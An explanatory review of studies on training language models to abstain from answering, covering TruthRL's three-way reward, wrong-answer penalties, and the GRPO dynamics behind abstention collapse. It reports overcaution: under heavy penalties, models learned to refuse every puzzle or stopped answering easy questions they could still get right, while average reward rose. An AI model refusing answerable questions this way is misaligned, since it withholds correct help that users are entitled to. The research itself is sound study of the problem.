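Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, which compares each reply's score with the average score for a group of replies to the same question. If three replies are wrong and one abstains, the average is −0.75, so training makes abstention more likely. If three are right and one abstains, the average is 0.75, so training makes abstention less likely. The same reward can therefore teach a model to abstain on some questions and answer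 others.

The table gives average results on four sets of questions, answered without access to retrieved documents. The right-or-wrong reward treats abstention as an error. The last column is calculated.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
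| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

With the three-way reward, Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with the right-or-wrong reward. Qwen gave 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses. Giving abstention half a point was a worse trade-off. On CRAG, the source of the training questions, it reduced Llama's right answers by another 6 per 100 and its wrong answers by only about 4, with retrieved documents available in both cases.

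The improvement carried over to the three sets of questions Wei and colleagues hadn't used for training, and to school mathematics, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its accuracy rose slightly. By contrast, an older method that fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed left Llama abstaining on 91.3% of the mathematics problems, most of which it could originally solve. All these tests have short answers, so they don't show whether a model trained to abstain would still do so when asked for an essay.

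In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) varied the penalty for wrong answers. They first stated the penalty in the prompt, but eleven leading models of the time typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even with a penalty of 100 points. The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B with the penalty on hard problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
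|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the number of wrong answers but lost one right answer per 100. Raising the penalty to 10 avoided another 3.5 wrong answers but lost almost 25 right ones, which makes sense only where a wrong answer does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. The pattern was similar for medical questions, including a set the model hadn't trained on.

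### How a penalty can lead to refusing everything

In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles, heavy penalties had a more drastic effect. With a penalty of 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training, then fell back to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model learned to abstain on every puzzle. The fixed three-way reward that *KARL* compares with its own method caused a similar problem. When every reply in a group is an abstention, the rewards are all equal, which leaves GRPO with no training signal.

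*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that has almost stopped answering a question may not recover. If the model answers with probability a, the reward's effect on that probability is proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when it answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks by the same factor, so it no longer returns the model to its earlier behavior.

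According to Che and colleagues, this collapse requires two conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, and the model's decisions on different questions must depend on a shared signal, so that failures on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. The logic puzzles fit the first condition. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right and 16% wrong. With a penalty of 5 for each wrong answer, it would score about 4 points per 100 puzzles, but it would score −76 with a penalty of 10 and −236 with a penalty of 20.

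Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5 1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia. On 500 questions the model was good at, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When made to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. In a single run, a 7B model stopped answering for about 6,000 steps and then began again. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises from below zero to zero as the model stops answering.

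GRPO can also change the effect of the penalty for wrong answers. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the spread of rewards in the group. When only one reply in a group attempts an answer, this division cancels the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5, which should make a model abstain when its confidence is below 82%, then acts like a penalty of 1, which sets the threshold at 50%.

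Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, so this distortion would not have affected them. Che and colleagues also suggest that the *TruthRL* training questions were easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than refusing. That explanation doesn't fit the results for Qwen without retrieved documents. When trained to answer nearly every CRAG question, it got 64.5% wrong and 35.3% right, yet after training with the three-way reward it still attempted about a third of them. The conditions for collapse may therefore be narrower than the theory suggests. In their language-model experiments, Che and colleagues also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, and they did not test refusals in free text.

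The proposed remedy is to make the model give an answer and a confidence score for every question during training, and to withhold low-confidence answers only when people use the model. The reward is similar to RLCR but gives correctness twice the weight of the Brier term. With equal weights, a model whose confidence matches its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p². Because p² is nearly flat around zero, a model that is almost always wrong on a question gains almost nothing from a small improvement. In the 1.5B model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions where the model was confident enough for its answer to be shown rose from 47% to about 80%.

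Mohamadi and colleagues reached a different conclusion on MATH. Whenever wrong answers carried a penalty, their models trained to abstain scored higher than one trained with an RLCR-style reward. The two trials used different models, questions and measures of confidence. Che and colleagues read confidence from the model's internal activity, so they have not shown that the model could state it equally well in words.
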